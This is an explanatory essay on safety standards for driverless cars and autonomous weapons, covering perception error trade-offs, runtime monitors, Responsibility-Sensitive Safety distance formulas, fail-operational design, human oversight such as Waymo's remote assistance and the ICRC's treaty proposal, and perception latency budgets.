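The braking table has a column for each kind of error because a system can make fewer of one kind by making more of the other. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026), a lidar study published this month, shows how far this trade-off can go. Each detector combined four separately trained neural networks. When their estimates of an object's position differed, or their confidence that it existed was low, the software could reject the detection and not pass it to the planner. The target was for no more than 1 per cent of accepted detections to be wrong, averaged over frames.

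Rejecting more detections makes this target easier to meet, but many of the rejected detections are real cars. Frames with no accepted detections count as free of error. In the extreme case where the software accepts detections in only one frame out of 100, the average therefore cannot exceed 1 per cent, even if all those detections are wrong.

Patel and Jung chose rejection thresholds under one condition and applied them unchanged under another, for example when moving from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain. Each threshold that still met the 1 per cent limit after the change rejected at least 71 per cent of the networks' correct car detections, so these never reached the planner.

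Missing a real car can be more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there, so Patel and Jung call for a second target for the minimum share of real cars that must reach the planner. They took their figures from research detectors and treated each frame as independent evidence. When they counted whole recordings instead, they had too few to show whether the 1 per cent limit held.

### Checking the main system while it runs

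A runtime monitor is a simpler component that checks the main system while it runs and can restrict or replace its output. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a perception system with two layers of such protection. The main path runs several different AI models side by side, so that no single model's failure disables it. An independent path runs alongside it, using conventional software without AI. If the AI models can no longer be trusted, the car falls back on the conventional path. That path can be cruder because the car then only needs to stop, which doesn't require identifying a solid object ahead as a pedestrian or a signpost.

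Detecting a fault is of little use if the car can no longer stop safely. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) addresses this problem in the planning software. It uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The paper's method requires every plan to leave open a fallback manoeuvre that reaches a safe state within a fixed number of steps. For example, a car using this method would not enter a narrow tunnel unless it could still stop safely inside if its cameras failed.

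To use the method, the designer has to set the largest perception error that still counts as normal. If the limit is too high, the car must always keep wide margins and drives too cautiously. If it is too low, small errors trigger the fallback and the car keeps interrupting its journey. Setting this limit is like choosing a detection threshold, except that a poor choice in either direction affects travel time and comfort more than safety.

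*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a learned planner with a separate safety layer in simulation. The planner proposed a path, and the layer checked whether that path would leave the road, hit anything or require impossible steering. If so, the car followed a fallback path. With the layer switched on, collisions fell by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5 per cent. These results mainly concern planning errors. The layer can only check for collisions with objects the perception system has detected, so it misses any pedestrian that system misses. For this reason, the monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* receives sensor data through a separate channel.

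### A formula for safe distance

Mobileye's best-known safeguard is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules that turn common-sense advice, such as not hitting the car in front and being careful where visibility is poor, into distances and accelerations that software can check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced the rules because proving safety through test driving would take billions of miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting the test again.

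The simplest rule covers one car following another. It imagines the worst reasonable case, in which the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating and takes a moment to respond. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_max. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

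Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), with ρ at 0.5 seconds, *a* at 2 m/s², b_min at 5 m/s² and b_max at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres before it starts to brake and another 96 metres while braking. The front car needs 56 metres to stop, so the safe distance is about 55 metres. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, closer to a human driver's, it would be 100 metres.

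Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must respond within the time ρ and then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the car in front if the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), by other researchers, uses formal verification to check the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

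The proof depends on assumed values such as b_max. If regulators set b_max very high, the guarantee covers almost any front car, but the rear car has to allow for every vehicle ahead stopping instantly. In the example, it would then need a gap of 111 metres, and traffic would hardly flow. Mobileye wants regulators to set these values because they determine what a driver may reasonably expect of others.

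RSS also assumes that the car's perception is accurate. If the safe gap is 55 metres and the true gap is 50, but the perception system reports 58, the car does not brake. If the system misses the vehicle ahead altogether, RSS cannot be applied to it. Oboril and colleagues accept this limitation and treat perception as the main remaining source of error once rules like RSS guard against planning errors.

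RSS defines responsibility, so it does not measure harm either. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light when the car is already too close to stop. The car must still brake, and must avoid her if it can do so without causing another accident. If it hits her, it is not responsible under RSS, but anyone who judges cars by the harm they cause would still count her injury.

### Staying able to stop

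The safeguards described so far depend on the car's computers and brakes still working. With no driver to take over, the car has to be fail-operational, meaning it can keep working safely after a fault, at least until it has stopped.

Engineers do this by duplicating parts. Comparing the results of two computers can show that one is wrong, but not which. With three, the system can use the result that two of them agree on. Alternatively, each of two computers can test itself and hand over to the other if it finds a fault. The computers need separate power supplies, or one short circuit could disable them all. The brakes need a second unit that can apply them if the main one fails, and the steering needs a second motor or a second set of windings. Oboril and colleagues consider this part of the car much better understood than perception, because engineers have long experience with hardware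 failures.

The kind of safe stop a car can make depends on which parts still work. A car that has lost one of several cameras may be able to drive slowly to a car park. A car with working sensors but a failed main computer can use its backup to pull onto the shoulder. A car that can no longer perceive anything has to brake in its lane with its hazard lights on, following the last path it detected as clear. To prepare for this, the main computer can keep sending the backup an updated stopping path. Braking gently at 4 m/s², the car relies on this old information for 3.5 seconds and 24 metres when stopping from 50 km/h, but for 7.5 seconds and more than 110 metres when stopping from 108 km/h.

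A stop meant to be safe can also do harm if the car assesses its situation incorrectly, as the Cruise robotaxi did when it pulled over. After a collision, a car needs some way to check that nobody is under or beside it before it makes a standard manoeuvre.

A small drone with several rotors that loses its link usually hovers briefly in case the connection returns, then climbs to a preset height that clears local obstacles, flies back to its starting point and lands. It needs enough battery charge to do this. From 3 kilometres away, a drone flying at 15 metres a second takes 200 seconds to return, but 300 against a headwind of 5 metres a second, so the software has to calculate the point of no return from the wind as well as the distance. If the drone has also lost satellite positioning, it may be unable to find its way back and have to land where it is. It then depends on its camera to find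 a clear patch of ground, so the safe stop again relies on perception. A drone with six or eight rotors can usually land after losing one, whereas a drone with four generally can't stay level and may need a parachute.

### Fewer harms than human drivers

Even a car with all these safeguards will sometimes crash, so its developers need a way to judge the harm that remains. In 2017, an ethics commission of the German transport ministry, quoted by Oboril and colleagues, held that licensing automated cars requires "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". This principle is usually called positive risk balance, and it is met if the cars prevent more deaths and injuries than they cause.

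In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation used this idea to argue for releasing driverless cars early. They compared releasing the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. In their model, early release saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the assumptions they tried. In the long term, waiting led to about the same number of deaths at best, and over half a million more at worst.

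Releasing driverless cars while they are less safe can save more lives than waiting, and a simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year. In the first scenario, driverless cars go on sale now, 10 per cent safer than human drivers, and gain 10 percentage points a year until they reach 90 per cent. In the second, they go on sale after ten years and are 90 per cent safer from the start. In both, their share of all driving grows by 5 percentage points a year after release.

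| Deaths avoided | Release now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 10 | 75,000 | 0 |
| Years 11 to 20 | 279,000 | 99,000 |
| Total | 354,000 | 99,000 |

Most of the difference arises in the second decade, when the cars in both futures are equally safe. Early release saves more lives in that decade because it has put far more of the cars on the road. The result depends mainly on whether early release brings safe cars into wide use sooner. If the cars released now never became more than 10 per cent safer than human drivers, they would prevent only 42,000 deaths in 20 years, and waiting would be better. Steady growth is not certain either, as the end of Cruise's robotaxi programme showed. The policy also requires someone who can tell a car that is 10 per cent safer than a human driver from one that is 10 per cent more dangerous.

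Comparing a self-driving car with the average driver also sets a rather low standard. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, note that human accident figures include people who drive drunk or while texting, which a computer does not do. A car that matches the average could therefore be worse than a sober, attentive driver.

### Weapons and the people who use them

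Autonomous weapons are compared with soldiers, which is more complicated because soldiers also choose where to use the weapons. Nathan Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that an autonomous weapon's reliability should be judged for a particular task and user, and that it makes little sense to ask whether the weapon is reliable in itself. On this view, the right comparison is between troops with autonomous weapons and troops with conventional ones.

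Even a rifle has no single rate of jamming, because it jams more often in a sandy desert than in a forest, and less often if the soldier keeps it clean. Wood also discusses anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the strongest radio source they can detect and generally cannot tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If troops fire one where both are present, it may well hit the civilian one. Wood blames the people who used the missile there and does not call it unreliable, since it did exactly what anyone familiar with it would expect.

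By the same logic, he thinks an autonomous weapon may be acceptable in some places without human supervision. His example is a machine that clears an enemy trench for a limited time, within a fixed area containing only military targets. An artillery shell fired at the same trench also involves no judgement during its flight.

Wood is right that a failure rate from a test range is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in a particular battle. But his standard is more demanding than his missile example suggests. If reliability depends on who uses the weapon, then a weapon that tired or badly trained crews predictably misuse is unreliable in their hands, even if the error is theirs. And good results with one army's crews don't show that the same weapon will be reliable for another army that buys it.

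*The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) also compares machines with humans, and its case for autonomous weapons does not require any fixed degree of compliance with the laws of war. The danger of a relative standard is that it can be lowered. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* finds the arguments for a ban unproven so far, but it expects many machine-learning designs to fail proper reliability tests, perhaps all of them for a time. It warns that the arms industry and interested militaries may then press for lower requirements.

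### New victims behind a better average

The most serious objection to judging machines by total harm is that they can reduce the total while harming people who would otherwise have been safe. If driverless cars prevent ten deaths among drunk drivers and cause two among cyclists, there are eight fewer deaths overall, but the two cyclists were killed by a risk that did not exist before. Koopman's imaginary fleet that kills only schoolchildren is an extreme case.

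Defenders of this view can reply that people harmed by delaying these systems did not agree to their risk either. But it doesn't follow that any distribution of deaths is acceptable as long as the total falls.

Mobileye now accepts that a good average is not enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua require a car to at least match human drivers' statistics and also to avoid unreasonable risks, as a careful human driver would. They want the company to state openly which risks it considers unreasonable. This improves on using an average alone, but it leaves that decision to the company.

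Another answer is to examine where and how badly a system fails instead of relying on a single average. In *When and How Severely*, two Nvidia engineers, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), added noise, fog and brightness changes to camera images from 1,996 real driving clips and measured how far the planned path of one of the company's driving models shifted. Averaged over all clips, the model tolerated noise up to level 50 on their scale. But in four of six well-sampled situations, including junctions and stop signals, it tolerated level 70, the highest tested. In a small sample of seven clips where the car had to nudge sideways, apparently to pass close to an obstacle, it tolerated only level 30. The overall limit was therefore too strict for some situations and possibly too lenient for another.

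The model's failures were not mildest in the situations where it tolerated the most noise. When noise changed the model's written explanation of what it was doing, the planned path also shifted by a very large amount in 11.8 per cent of cases at stop signals, compared with 2.9 per cent in simple lane-keeping. These shifts are only a stand-in for harm, since nothing crashed. Still, a developer who published only the average would have hidden how noise tolerance and the severity of failures varied between situations.

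If a fleet's results are broken down by type of victim and type of crash, regulators can require that no group be worse off than with human drivers. This meets much of the objection, but it is less simple than counting total harm and requires enough data on each group for a comparison. It would not necessarily ban a car that is safer overall but worse around school buses. The operator could route the car away from school buses until the fault is fixed, as Koopman proposed for Waymo, and the car would go on preventing crashes elsewhere.

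## The view that a human must remain able to intervene

Supporters of human control want a person to be able to correct or stop a machine when it encounters something its designers never considered. They doubt that engineers can foresee enough of what can go wrong to prove that errors are rare or to design a machine that handles them safely. For weapons, they also believe a human should make certain decisions even if the machine never misread an image.

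### What a person adds

On the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, eight of the jets lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) uses the case to show how complex software can fail in a way that testing did not reveal, even though the date line was well known. The pilots got home by following the tanker aircraft flying with them.

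People are also useful as a check because they make different mistakes. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks labelled patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Those networks are long out of date, but his point does not depend on their error rate. People cannot easily predict a network's mistakes if those mistakes make no sense to them, but they will often recognise one on sight.

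Drivers and soldiers often have to judge intent as well. A pedestrian who raises an arm may be greeting a friend or trying to stop the car, and a human driver can usually tell which from the rest of the scene. A person, unlike a classifier, can also be held accountable for a decision. A court can ask a driver or an officer what they knew and punish them for recklessness, which gives them a reason to be careful.

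### Four ways to divide the decisions

How much a human adds depends on which decisions the human actually makes. Four common arrangements divide them very differently.

| Arrangement | What the human decides | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who supervises a Level 2 car | At every moment, whether the steering and speed are right, and when to override them | How to steer and brake until the driver overrides it |
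| Driver on call in a Level 3 car | How to drive after a takeover request | All the driving before that, and when to request a takeover |
| Remote assistant | The answer to the vehicle's question | When to ask, whether to use the answer, and all the driving |
| Drone operator who selects a target | Which object to attack, whether the attack is lawful, and when to start it | Where the chosen object is in each new image, and how to steer towards it |

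The supervising driver has the broadest role, because this driver must notice errors unprompted as well as correct them. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", for example, requires constant human supervision despite its name, as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out.

A driver on call does not have to watch the road, but then depends on the car to detect its own problems. If the perception system misses a stopped lorry and no other check reveals the error, the car does not request a takeover, and the driver may not intervene even though the brake pedal works.

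### Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo's cars contact a remote agent when they meet an ambiguous situation. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with traffic cones in an unusual pattern, where the car sends a query about which lane the cones close. The agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has perceived, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The agent may answer with a simple fact, a lane to use or, in the most complex cases, a proposed path.

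In February, Senator Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its specialists can only give advice, and that a lorry must stay safe even if nobody answers its request. Waymo gave a similar assurance about its cars. It has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 cars. The agents do not watch the cars continuously. Each request goes to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that kind of task, and the answer takes seconds on average. The car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

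Waymo does not intend these requests as a way to avoid collisions. In Santa Monica, California, one of its cars braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

The car can also reject an agent's suggestion, according to Waymo. In one of the company's videos, an agent proposes a path and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that path. This protection is weaker when the agent is asked to interpret a scene. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how an empty Waymo in Austin stopped on 12 January for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in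 Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

Markey's office says the incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A likely explanation is that the car could check some kinds of advice much better than others. It can compare a proposed path with what its sensors detect, such as a cyclist. But it requested help with the bus because it needed more information, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer. The car had stopped correctly, then moved illegally after the human answered.

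All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene, so it is unknown how much these fleets depend on human help. What the staff can do also varies by company. At May Mobility, agents can approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. Tesla's operators can take control and drive at up to 10 miles per hour, which is remote driving. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but says it has used this only in training.

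### Choosing the target before the software locks on

With some attack drones, an operator watches the video and marks an object. The software then finds that object in each new image and steers the drone towards it. It may be able to continue if the drone loses its link to the operator, for example because an enemy jams the signal. The operator has already decided to attack, and the software only has to keep track of the target.

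In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon strikes when its sensor data match a general profile, such as the shape and heat signature of a type of vehicle. A missile that picks its own target after launch meets this definition, but locking on to a target that a person has already chosen does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

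However, the operator's decision can go out of date. If the link fails ten seconds before impact, nobody can call off the attack when a soldier climbs out of the targeted lorry with raised hands or a bus pulls up beside it. The tracker may also lose the lorry behind trees and pick up a similar one on the other side, so that the drone hits a lorry the operator did not choose.

### Repeating the same mistake

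Scharre argues for human approval mainly because it limits how many times a weapon can repeat a mistake. He assumes that an autonomous weapon works under most conditions and that its use can be lawful, then asks what happens when it fails. If a weapon needs approval for each attack, an operator who sees it hit the wrong target can refuse the next one. Without that check, it may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

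He calls the harm a system could do before a human corrects it its *damage potential*. For a weapon, this depends on:

- how dangerous its task and surroundings are
- how fast it attacks and how much ammunition it carries
- how far it can reach
- how long a human takes to correct it.

Suppose a weapon carries 12 rounds, fires one every ten seconds, and has a software fault that makes it classify civilian lorries as military ones. An operator who must approve each shot might approve the first by mistake, see the result and refuse the second, so the weapon makes one wrong strike. If the operator only supervises, and takes a minute to notice the problem and halt the weapon, it makes six. If nobody can reach the weapon, it makes 12, as long as lorries keep appearing. Identical weapons share the fault, so 50 that nobody can reach could make 600 wrong strikes.

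The same multiplication applies to cars. Waymo's school bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles because they used the same generation of its driving system.

Scharre concedes that a human in the loop may not prevent the first mistake, and that keeping one there can put an army at a disadvantage. He also recognises that some controls are useless. In dense motorway traffic, a self-driving car's steering wheel gives an inattentive person "merely the illusion of control", though an attentive person might usefully stop a slow-moving car. His argument therefore supports human control only where the person can act before the machine does most of its damage.

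### The Red Cross position

The ICRC would still object even if weapons seldom malfunctioned. Under the laws of war, the rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The ICRC argues that both rules require judgements about a particular situation, and that humans must make these judgements and answer for them.

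An ATR system might correctly detect a person with a rifle, but this does not establish that the person is a lawful target under the principle of distinction. A soldier laying down a weapon to surrender can look much like one about to raise it and fire. Even governments disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk. A soldier who is wounded can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds.

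The status of objects changes too. A civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops to the front is a military objective only while it serves that purpose. Better recognition of lorries would not help a vision system distinguish it from an identical lorry full of fleeing civilians.

Proportionality also requires weighing the military value of a strike against the expected harm to civilians. Destroying a tank may matter a great deal during an enemy advance and very little a day later, and the expected harm depends on whether the tank is in an empty field or beside a clinic. A classifier that outputs "tank" and a position does not measure either the value or the harm. With an autonomous weapon, the commander must weigh them before activation, for every strike the weapon might make throughout the area and period in which it is active.

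A human watching a blurred video feed may not know who is in the lorry either, and the ICRC acknowledges that such decisions are already hard for people. Its argument is strongest when the human has information that the weapon's target profile lacks, such as reports from troops nearby, and much weaker when the human has only the same data as the software.

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also limit how long, how widely and how many times they could attack. A human should be able to supervise and deactivate them "to the maximum extent feasible", and where this is not feasible, they must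 be able to destroy or disable themselves.

The ICRC therefore does not demand human approval of every strike. Like the strict view of driverless cars, its proposal restricts machines to conditions in which people can predict what they will do. In an earlier paper, the ICRC (2019) noted that civilian standards for autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars set stringent requirements for human supervision and deactivation, or for a fail-safe. Today's robotaxis, which have no one at the wheel, depend heavily on the fail-safe.

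The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds. Its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* bases this objection on human agency, dignity and moral responsibility, and finds these concerns most acute when a weapon targets people. In its recommendations to governments, the ICRC objects to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. Test results cannot settle this objection. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, people who judge weapons by the harm they cause would have a strong reason to prefer it, but those who think a person must decide to take a life could still reject it.

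### What makes control meaningful

Campaigners and many governments want weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", but they disagree about what this requires. At a Red Cross expert meeting, the British campaigner Richard Moyes spoke about "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which suggests that a human must control each attack. Under the ICRC's proposal for weapons that attack objects, people would exercise much of the control by setting limits before activation.

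Scharre separates *meaningful* control, which raises questions of legal and moral responsibility, from *effective* control, which concerns safety. To have effective control, an operator must be able to predict what the system will do in its surroundings and correct it when it does something else.

Two invented cases show why a human in the loop is not enough. In the first, an operator approves 200 strikes an hour, with 18 seconds for each, and sees only a box labelled "tank". In the second, a naval commander spends a day checking that a stretch of sea is empty of other vessels, then releases a weapon that attacks one type of submarine and cannot be recalled. The operator, who approves every strike, knows much less about what will be hit than the commander, who cannot intervene after launch.

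Scharre would not be satisfied with the first arrangement, since he assumes that operators have enough information for an informed decision, "not merely pro forma approval". Counting approvals is therefore a poor test of control. But if careful programming and planning alone were enough, almost any weapon could meet the requirement for human control. The naval commander also loses control if an unexpected vessel enters the area, because nobody can then stop the weapon.

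### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system may end up mainly taking the blame when the system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little real control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

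One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots in control of an aircraft that was still flying normally. They misread the situation and stalled the aircraft. Scharre attributes their confusion partly to poor displays and automation that the crew could not easily understand. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the role of the people who designed those systems.

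The legal response to the Tempe crash is another example. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault, but Uber had designed both the car and the job of watching it.

Supporters of human control can reply that Elish's argument counts against badly designed roles, not against human involvement itself. A well-designed role gives the person enough time, information and authority for the decisions they are responsible for, and the company is responsible for the rest.

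By this standard, Waymo's remote assistance has some good features. An agent deals with one request at a time, can rewind the video, and does not have to save a moving car from a crash. But Waymo also says it withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent has retrained. This may be sensible when an agent has been careless. Retraining is not enough, though, if a single wrong answer can send a car past a school bus. Waymo could also require a second agent to confirm the answer before the car moves.

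The reply works only where such a role is possible. A stopped car can usually stay where it is until someone answers, and a drone can delay firing until an operator has looked again. When a car is heading for a pedestrian at 50 km/h, there is no time to wait for a person, and making a distant or distracted person responsible for stopping it would recreate the role that Elish criticised.

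## How much time the machine has to see and act

When someone steps in front of a moving car, its onboard computers usually have to respond within a second or two. A perception system that takes too long fails even if its answer is right. Suppose it reports a pedestrian's position correctly, but 0.4 seconds after the camera took the picture. By then a car at 50 km/h has moved 5.6 metres, and the pedestrian has walked 60 centimetres, perhaps from the kerb into the lane. If the car needed those 5.6 metres to stop, the late report can lead to a collision, just as a missed detection would.

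### From stopping distance to detection range

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the car's speed, a is its deceleration under braking, and t is the latency, the time from when the object comes into view until the brakes take hold. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), braking at 6 m/s² takes 75 metres, and every 100 milliseconds of latency adds 3 metres.

Those 3 metres matter because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. If an obstacle is exactly at the stopping distance, a car that brakes 100 milliseconds late hits it at 6 metres a second (22 km/h), and one that brakes 200 milliseconds late hits it at about 30 km/h.

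The same formula gives the distance at which the perception system must detect an object. With a latency of half a second, the car needs 90 metres. A camera that takes ten pictures a second can add another 100 milliseconds, or 3 metres, if the object comes into range just after a picture is taken. Stopping 2 metres short of the object brings the total to 95 metres. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the total is 170 metres.

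Engineers can also work backwards from the detection range R to the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − a × t

If fog cuts the range to 60 metres, a car with the same latency and dry-road brakes must drive no faster than 24 metres a second, or 86 km/h. A car with a slower computer or a shorter view can therefore still be safe, as long as it slows down to match.

### Where the half-second goes

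The half-second has to cover every step from the camera to the brakes. The table shows one way to divide it, with invented figures.

| Stage | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing and reading out the image | 40 ms | 1.2 m |
| Transferring data to the computer and between programs | 40 ms | 1.2 m |
| Inference, the neural network's calculations | 50 ms | 1.5 m |
| Tracking, with two more frames to confirm the object | 200 ms | 6.0 m |
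| Planning | 20 ms | 0.6 m |
| Actuation, while the brakes build up force | 150 ms | 4.5 m |
| Total | 500 ms | 15.0 m |

Inference takes only a tenth of this budget, and measurements on real vehicles show that the other stages can take longer. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) studied a remotely driven test car with a total delay of 500 milliseconds, and attributed about 120 of them to the camera and 270 to the steering. The researchers estimated the steering figure by subtracting the other delays they had measured.

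Moving data inside the computer can also add delay. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) timed Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a Level 4 vehicle. In the perception stage, passing data between programs took about as long as detecting and tracking objects. The researchers calculated, partly from estimates, that their own messaging software would save an average of 232 milliseconds between perception and decision, in which time a vehicle moving at 30 metres a second travels about 7 metres.

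Inference time depends heavily on the model. In a simulated car, *Beyond Planning* (2026) found that perception took about 16 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond cycle. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested much larger models on a real vehicle. The models had to finish a plan within 1.2 seconds of the exposure of the newest image. One of them, DriveVA, typically took 1.5 seconds. A car at 30 metres a second travels 45 metres in that time, before it starts to brake. Another model missed the deadline by 4 milliseconds. Inference time alone understated the full delay from image to plan.

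### Why the slowest frame matters

A car with low average latency can still react too late if its vision system is slow at the moment someone steps into the road. *FALCON* (2026) timed a standard image-recognition network over 100,000 frames, equivalent to just under three hours of driving at ten frames a second. On the Orin NX, a computer module of a kind used in vehicles and robots, the slowest frame took 4.4 times as long as the median one. On a data-centre graphics chip, the ratio reached 23.6 in the worst run.

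If the median frame takes 50 milliseconds, the slowest takes 220 milliseconds on the first chip and almost 1.2 seconds on the second. During the second chip's delay, a car at 30 metres a second travels 35 metres. Yet one frame that slow in every 100,000 raises the average by only about a hundredth of a millisecond.

If one frame is slow to process, tracking software can extend the track of an object it is already following. A slow frame is most dangerous when it is the first to show a new object, because the software has no earlier track to extend.

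Processing a frame can take longer when the chip gets hot and reduces its speed, or when other programs compete for the same memory and processors. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) found rare but long delays when the main processor was also busy with other work, even with one of its cores reserved for the time-critical loop. The delays did not appear when the graphics processor ran the loop by itself.

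Testing cannot rule out a frame slower than any measured so far. In the *FALCON* tests, the worst time on Orin kept rising throughout the test. A safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) therefore needs a worst-case execution time, a limit that no frame will exceed. *FALCON* proposes to get this limit from a chip whose circuits engineers configure for a fixed task. A predictable chip can still be slow. *FALCON* tested its 100-millisecond deadline on a substitute workload, and the full perception pipeline took about 1.3 seconds.

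### Choosing a model that fits the budget

A car's computer has to share its time between perception, planning and less urgent jobs such as recording data. A real-time scheduler decides which job runs next, so that urgent work meets its deadline. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UrgenGo*, tested a new scheduler on a self-driving bus with 11 chains of tasks. It cut the share of missed deadlines by 61 per cent compared with the best earlier scheduler, but would still miss about four deadlines for every ten the earlier one missed.

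A planner with a 100-millisecond deadline can rely on a detector that always takes 90 milliseconds, but not on one that usually takes 40 and occasionally takes 130. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) likewise prioritizes stable timing within the deadline over speeding up the slowest frames.

The chip in a production car can do only a limited amount of computation in 100 milliseconds, so designers often have to reject the most accurate model. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that image resolution is one of the main trade-offs. Doubling an image's width and height in pixels lets a detector find the same object at about twice the distance, but the network then has four times as many pixels to process.

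Suppose one detector finds pedestrians at 60 metres and takes 50 milliseconds, while a more accurate version finds them at 120 metres and takes 200. On a motorway at 30 metres a second, the more accurate version sees 60 metres further, and the car travels 4.5 metres during the extra delay. In town at 14 metres a second, a pedestrian may step out from behind a van 15 metres ahead. The extra range is then useless, and during the extra delay the car uses up about 2 metres that it may need to stop. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) deals with this by changing the balance between speed and accuracy as the scene changes.

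### Scoring the answer when it arrives

Detector tests traditionally compare each result with the image it came from, however long the detector took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li et al., 2020) proposed a stricter test, which feeds in images at their real pace and repeatedly compares the detector's latest output with the true positions of objects at that moment.

Suppose a vehicle fills a box 100 pixels wide and moves 20 pixels sideways between frames. If a detector draws the box perfectly but delivers it one frame late, the box shares 80 pixels with the true one, out of the 120 they cover together. The overlap score is 0.67, which passes the common threshold of 0.5. If the box arrives three frames late, the score is 40 divided by 160, or 0.25, and the same box counts as both a false alarm and a miss. A slow detector also has to skip frames while it is busy (*Real-time Object Detection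 for Streaming Perception*, 2022).

In the 2020 experiments, the best detector under this test fell between the fastest and the most accurate. Tracking objects between detections and forecasting their motion also improved results. A detector could sometimes give fresher results by waiting for the next frame. Suppose frames arrive every 33 milliseconds and detection takes 60. When the detector finishes its first frame, the newest frame is already 27 milliseconds old, so a result based on it will be 87 milliseconds old. If the detector waits 7 milliseconds for the next frame, its result will be only 60 milliseconds old.

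Later researchers concentrated on forecasting. The 2022 detector, StreamYOLO, was trained to predict where objects would be in the next frame. According to *DaDe* (2022), it achieved the best accuracy at the time but could fail badly when processing took longer than one frame, because it could predict only one frame ahead. Newer methods adjust the forecast to the actual delay. *4DSegStreamer* (2025) describes one that predicts several future frames and selects the best match. It also describes lidar systems that process each sweep in slices instead of waiting for the full scan. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the test to three-dimensional positions and random delays.

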